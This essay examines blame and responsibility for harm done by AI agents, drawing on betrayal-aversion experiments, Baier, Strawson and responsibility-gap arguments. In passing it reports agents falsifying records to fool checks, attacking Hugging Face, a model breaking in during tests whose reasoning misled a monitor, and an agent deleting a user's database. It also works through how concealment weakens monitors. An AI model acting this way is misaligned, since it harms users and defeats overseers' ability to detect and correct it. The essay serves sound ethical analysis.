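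Employers already pay for some deliberate wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. Making a company pay for its agent's deliberate harm may still seem unfair if the company took every reasonable precaution. The disagreement with Ayres and Balkin is therefore partly about who should pay when a careful company's agent deliberately causes harm. Their objective standards could lead to the same result if lawmakers chose strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was.

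Attributing intent to an AI is harder to avoid when a rule depends on intent. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect agents to become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if humans did them, and want developers to design them to obey the law. But theft requires intent, which is why a traveller who picks up the wrong suitcase by mistake is not a thief. An agent can't avoid theft unless someone has decided what would make its conduct theft.

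SB 53 has the same difficulty. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct that would be murder or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human", and both crimes depend on a state of mind. A court applying this definition would have to imagine a human in the agent's place and decide what that human wanted and knew. A functional test could help, such as whether, in a case of theft, the agent registered that the money belonged to someone else and chose to transfer it in order to keep it. The problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks, which the Act lists without comparing them to a human crime.

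The case for considering a machine's aim is also stronger before any harm has occurred. A negligence suit normally requires a loss, and a failed attempt may cause none. OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool a check that did not exist, so no one had any damage to claim for. Ayres and Balkin's approach seems right for deciding who should pay after an attack, but a regulator who wants to prevent the next one has good reason to ask what the agents were trying to do.

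## The air bag experiments: whether betrayal by a safety device is a different wrong

A court can decide who pays for a harm without asking what the machine was trying to do. The person it hurt may still feel that a machine that betrayed them did something worse than one that broke. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published experiments suggesting that people react this way even to air bags, which have no aims.

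### Choosing the more dangerous car

Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of Car A had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of Car B had a 1% chance, plus an additional 0.01% chance of being killed by the air bag as it deployed. According to Sunstein's *Moral heuristics* (2005), more than two-thirds of participants chose Car A, despite its higher total risk.

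Among 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, 200 would die in Car A and 101 in Car B. Suppose that a death caused by the air bag is *w* times as bad as a death from the impact. Car A is then the better choice only if

0.02 < 0.01 + 0.0001w,

which means that *w* must be more than 100.

A control group chose between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, with no mention of the air bag killing anyone, and preferred the lower one. Sunstein concludes that people were not confused about the numbers. But the control group, as he describes it, saw the total already added up, so its choice does not show that the other participants had done the addition.

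Koehler and Gershoff found the same pattern with vaccines that might cause disease and with smoke alarms. They wrote that people would double their risk of death from crashes, fires and diseases to avoid a small chance of "betrayal", in which a safety device causes the harm it is supposed to prevent. The Skeptical OB's blog post *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011) describes a later version of the smoke alarm question. Participants chose between an apartment whose alarm left occupants with a 2% chance of dying in a fire at night and one whose alarm could itself malfunction.

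The 2003 experiments also covered betrayals by people. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) reports that participants saw more betrayal in treason by a military officer than by an orchestra conductor. Unlike the officer, who had a duty to protect the country, an air bag has no duties, although its whole purpose is to protect the driver.

### What later experiments found

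*Safety First* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports five further studies of what weakens the effect. People more often chose the safer product when the betrayal was an omission instead of an action, when the researchers added positive imagery, and when they showed the risks visually. The last result could mean that some people had trouble comparing the percentages, though Koehler and Gershoff attribute it to a weaker emotional response.

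Participants also showed less betrayal aversion when choosing for someone else. Sunstein had proposed this as a purer test of whether the reaction is a moral judgement, and expected much the same result as before. If being killed by an air bag were a graver wrong, it should be as grave for a friend as for oneself. The result suggests that part of the reaction is dread of dying in a particular way.

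The effect has also appeared with a real medical decision. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) surveyed 888 Americans in March 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, following a plan registered in advance. More than a third were averse to betrayal, and vaccine acceptance fell by between 8% and 26%, depending on the source of the betrayal. It fell most when the source was scientists or the government. This suggests that people may be thinking about whoever stands behind a product as much as about the product.

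Economists study betrayal between people with a trust game. In one version, a player can keep $10 or take a chance on receiving either $15 or $8. For some players, a partner decides which; for others, a lottery does. A player who cared only about the average payoff would take the chance if the probability *p* of the good result satisfied

15p + 8(1 − p) > 10,

which gives p > 2/7, or about 29%. Players facing a lottery wanted at least 37% on average, but players facing a partner wanted 54%, according to Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *How to explain risky choices in trust games*. They add that a 2007 study only partly replicated this result. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, ran similar experiments in six countries and found that people were generally less willing to take a risk when it came from another person than when it came from chance.

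Aimone and colleagues gave both games to the same 56 students and compared each student's answers:

| Group | Share of students | Lowest acceptable odds, person decides | Lowest acceptable odds, chance decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted better odds from a person | 44.6% | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| Treated both alike | 23.2% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| Wanted better odds from chance | 32.1% | 42.8% | 63.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 53.5% | 49.4% |

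The average difference was only about four percentage points, because nearly a third of the students had the opposite preference. The split was 25 students averse to betrayal and 18 the other way, which chance could easily produce. Betrayal aversion is probably real, but it is far from universal, and its size depends on how researchers measure it.

### Blaming a robot pilot

None of these experiments involved a machine that selects a harmful action. The physicist César Hidalgo and his colleagues asked people to judge similar acts by humans and by machines. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* summarises the result as "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." When participants judged a person, the effect of the harm depended on how intentional it seemed. They judged machines almost entirely on the harm, and so judged them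 more harshly than people for accidents.

This is hard to reconcile with the air bag experiments. Someone who judged machines purely by outcomes would have picked Car B. Perhaps people use one standard to judge harm to someone else and another when they imagine their own death.

People may also judge a machine differently if it seems more like an agent. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) varied a machine's apparent ability to plan and act, and its apparent ability to feel. Participants judged the machine more as they would a human when it seemed better able to plan and act, but not when it seemed better able to feel. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* finds that people blame an AI more when they perceive it as having a mind. People may therefore give an agent that plans a break-in some of the blame they would give a burglar, even if they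 are sure it feels nothing.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) studied responses to a deliberate killing. Its 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, were told about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs soldiers who are surrendering. In half the stories the pilot was an experienced human, and in the rest it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

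Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but still rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany. In Japan, the rating was too close to the midpoint to tell. They held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI. Averaged over pilot and general, responsibility did not differ significantly between the two versions, as if participants were dividing a fixed amount of blame.

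The questions covered only the pilot and the general, so participants could not blame the company that built the AI. They had also read that the AI made its own decisions. Some may have assigned the AI responsibility that they would otherwise have assigned to its makers.

Experiments on blame for traffic accidents have had mixed results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious crash, and another in which people judged the automated crash more harshly. In *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), participants never blamed a piece of property more than its owner.

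We have less evidence on whether people feel betrayed by an AI. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) asked 28 people about an AI that reveals, after many years, that it has been using someone's information to improve itself and increase profit. Six called this bad, six called it good, and most had mixed feelings. Five said the user should have known better, and nobody described it as disloyalty. But the study was small and many online services already do something similar, so people might react differently to an agent that sabotaged their work.

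### Trust, reliance and ill will

How people feel about betrayal does not settle whether it is a separate wrong. The best-known argument that it is starts from the distinction between trust and mere reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). To trust someone, on Baier's account, is to rely on their good will towards you, which leaves you open to harm if they turn out to lack it. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied only on his habits when they used his regular walks as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Similarly, shoppers who no longer trust one another may still rely on fear of the security guards to stop anyone poisoning the food.

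An air bag has no good will to rely on, so by this standard it can only disappoint. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) quotes a looser definition of trust in automation, as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty, and describes betrayal as the trusted party not acting as expected or promised. This account of betrayal seems too broad if failing to act as expected is enough, because Kant would then have betrayed his neighbours by oversleeping.

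Baier allowed that people can trust firms and nations as well as individuals, so a driver can trust the company that makes the air bag. The vaccine survey fits this view, since betrayal mattered most when scientists or the government were behind it. But Car B's maker broke no trust in the experiment, because participants knew the risk before they chose. The patients who received overdoses from the Therac-25 have a stronger complaint of betrayal, because its manufacturer had assured hospitals that an overdose was impossible and kept doing so after patients had been burned.

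An AI agent is a harder case than an air bag. Baier thought that trusting someone with something we value means leaving them some discretion about how to look after it, and a user who gives an agent access to a database does exactly that. Unlike an air bag, the agent has discretion and can use it badly. Its good will remains doubtful. If good will can be understood functionally, it might mean giving weight to people's interests even when nobody is checking. Claude Mythos 5 fell short of that during its break-in. In reruns, a reminder about the limits of its task lost its effect within a few turns. People who depend on such a model would do better to rely on its monitors, much as the shoppers rely on the guards.

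P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) offers a different test. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I won't resent the accident. Resentment is a response to the attitude an injury expresses, whether ill will or mere indifference.

Strawson described two kinds of excuse. Some, such as "he didn't know" or "she was pushed", show that the injury expressed no ill will, though we could still resent the person on another occasion. Others, such as "he's only a child", lead us to suspend resentment more generally. We then take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train the person.

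The incidents of 2026 show little evidence of malice, but indifference is a more plausible charge, since OpenAI's agents rarely considered the trouble they were causing Hugging Face. A lack of concern can't be enough to warrant resentment, because a brick lacks concern too and nobody resents it. The thing must have a capacity for concern that it failed to use. The closest these systems come to meeting Strawson's condition is that some of OpenAI's agents did refuse on ethical grounds, and Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet.

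They still seem to fall short of it. Resentment is partly a demand that the other person recognise what they did and treat us differently in future. Replit's agent wrote an apology at its user's request, and the next day he found his database gone. The companies have responded to their models by sealing off tests and changing the training, which is the objective attitude in practice. This could change if future systems kept commitments and learned from complaints over a long relationship. At present, a person who resents one of these agents is probably making the same kind of mistake as someone who kicks a broken printer, though a more understandable one.

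### Equal harms

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would say that none of this makes the harm any worse. A driver's death is just as bad whether the air bag or the steering wheel caused it. Losing a database is just as bad for its owner whether the agent that deleted it misunderstood a command or wanted to hide its mistakes. On this view, money spent on preventing "betrayals" is wasted if it could have prevented more harm of an ordinary kind.

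Sunstein accepts that betrayal by a person can do extra damage. A family robbed by its babysitter loses money and may never feel comfortable with a babysitter again. He thinks people have turned this into a rule of thumb, "Punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust", and that the rule leads to mistakes when they apply it to products. In his view, a driver should choose an air bag if and only if it reduces the total risk.

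In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) reply that a product can do some of the same extra damage. An air bag that kills drivers who would otherwise have survived may destroy their families' trust in car makers and safety agencies. In one of the 2003 studies, people's negative emotions about an exploding air bag were linked to a sense that the social order was breaking down. Koehler and Gershoff agree that avoiding betrayal whatever the sacrifice would be unreasonable, but see nothing irrational in giving something up to avoid it.

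That seems right, but these drivers accepted a much higher risk of death. For Car A to be the better choice, the lost trust and other side effects of one air bag death would have to be as bad as about 100 further deaths. That is hard to believe, especially since each of those deaths also leaves a grieving family, who might well ask why the car had the weaker air bag.

Ritov (2005), in *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules*, suggests that some such choices come from moral rules that people hold deliberately, even if the rules began as gut reactions. Someone might sincerely believe, for example, that a protector must never kill. Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, answers that we can identify some moral errors without adopting a contentious moral theory. The air bag choice is a good candidate for such an error, because a rule against killing by protectors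 makes sense as a demand on guards and doctors but is an odd reason for a driver to double her own risk of death.

Disliking betrayal can also be useful. Aimone and Houser (2011) found that groups that included people averse to betrayal achieved higher levels of reciprocity. In related experiments, when investors could not learn that a partner had betrayed them, more partners did so, perhaps because they knew they would no longer hurt anyone's feelings, and trust collapsed. Anger at betrayal may thus keep people honest. An air bag can't respond to anger. Its manufacturer can, but a buyer who rejects Car B punishes the company that made the safer car.

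Punishment often fails to achieve its purpose in this way. Sunstein describes an experiment on penalties for harm from vaccines and birth control pills. In one version, a higher penalty would lead companies to make safer products, and in the other, it would lead them to withdraw the product and leave less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both.

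A non-consequentialist can also think that intention bears mainly on how we judge agents. T. M. Scanlon, for example, argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an agent's intention usually does not determine whether an act was permissible. Intention affects what the act means for the agent's relations with other people, and it helps us predict what the agent will do next.

The second point gives even a strict consequentialist a reason to care about a machine's aims. Suppose two agents each delete a file worth $1,000. One misread the file's name, and better labels would prevent another loss. The other deleted it to hide a failed test, and may look for a different way to hide the next one. The losses are equal, but the second agent's expected future harm is larger, and better labels won't reduce it. So the difference lies in what harm to expect and how to prevent it. The air bag's 0.01% already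 includes all the harm to expect, so the same reaction is a mistake in Car B.

### Who answers for what a machine chose?

If resenting the machine makes little sense, we might blame the people behind it, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody deserves the blame. People are culpable only for things they have enough control over. A driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she drove responsibly and had the car checked regularly. Matthias thought the makers and users of machines that keep learning after they leave the factory are in the same position, because nobody can fully predict what such a machine will do.

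Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, for reasons of its own and with no targeting error, a case that Kneer and Christen later adapted for their experiment. They set out the general argument in three steps:

1. A self-learning, autonomous machine cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
2. In some situations, no programmer, owner or user can justly be held responsible either.
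3. In those situations, there is a "responsibility gap": nobody can justly be held responsible for the harm.

Sparrow argued that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. He compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires someone to answer for each death.

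The second step is the weaker one. Makers may be unable to foresee a particular act but still know that acts of that kind are possible. OpenAI could hardly have predicted its agents' message board, but researchers had for years been publishing examples of systems exploiting loopholes, and OpenAI staff had looked into a test that was using the board and let the test continue. A company that knows such conduct is possible and takes no reasonable precautions is at least negligent, and may be reckless. Sparrow's comparison with parents also fails here, because parents do not release thousands of copies of a child and switch off the safeguards.

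In a related reply, Sven Nyholm argues that people who supervise AI can be responsible for its conduct, as supervisors sometimes are for their staff's. Kneer and Christen's participants partly agreed. They blamed the general more for sending an AI than for sending a human, but less than they blamed a human pilot.

The replies leave a smaller gap. A negligent company is guilty of taking a bad risk, which is a lesser wrong than deliberately attacking someone. If the company took every reasonable precaution and its agent attacked someone anyway, it may not be guilty of anything. The same is true of the driver who checked her wheels, and nobody thinks her accident requires a new theory of responsibility. Unlike her accident, the agent's attack resembles a crime, so people keep looking for a criminal.

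John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap", and worries that people will satisfy their wish to punish by punishing the wrong target. Kraaijeveld replies in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the wish cannot justify punishing anyone when nobody is to blame, and that people have a responsibility to control it. That is sound advice, but someone may still owe the victim an explanation. Kneer and Christen cite work that separates culpability from *accountability*, the ability to explain what happened and why. A blameless company can still be accountable by investigating, publishing what it finds and compensating the people its agent hurt.

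### Does concealment excuse the makers?

When a machine hides what it is doing, its makers seem to have an excuse, because they need to know what it is doing to control it. An employer whose bookkeeper forges the accounts is less to blame for the missing money than one who watched the bookkeeper take it. This holds even if the machine doesn't intend to deceive, as with the digital organisms that stalled whenever Charles Ofria tested them.

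The excuse weakens once the employer has reason to suspect forgery, because tidy accounts are then much less reassuring. The same is true of AI. Suppose that a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is misbehaving. Its monitor catches 90% of open misconduct but only 20% of hidden misconduct, and never raises a false alarm. If any misconduct would be open, a clean report lowers the probability to

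(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1%.

If any misconduct would be hidden, it lowers the probability only to

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%.

A company that has never had reason to expect concealment can honestly believe its risk is 1%. One that knows its agents may hide misconduct faces a risk of up to 8%, and must either find a better check or justify going ahead. The makers are therefore less responsible the first time concealment happens, if they could not have expected it, but have a stronger duty to check from then on.

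OpenAI can hardly use this excuse for the attack on Hugging Face. Some of its agents altered their records, but they described their plans openly in reasoning that the company was not monitoring. Anthropic has a somewhat stronger case for its tests, because when it later ran an existing monitor on the break-in, Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor. A company could reasonably have missed this once, but now that Anthropic has published the result, neither it nor its competitors can claim to be surprised.

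Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate how much their machines hid from them. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that people who delegate a task to a machine can escape punishment more easily than people who delegate it to another human. If "the model concealed it" were always a good defence, companies could strengthen their defence by monitoring their agents less closely.
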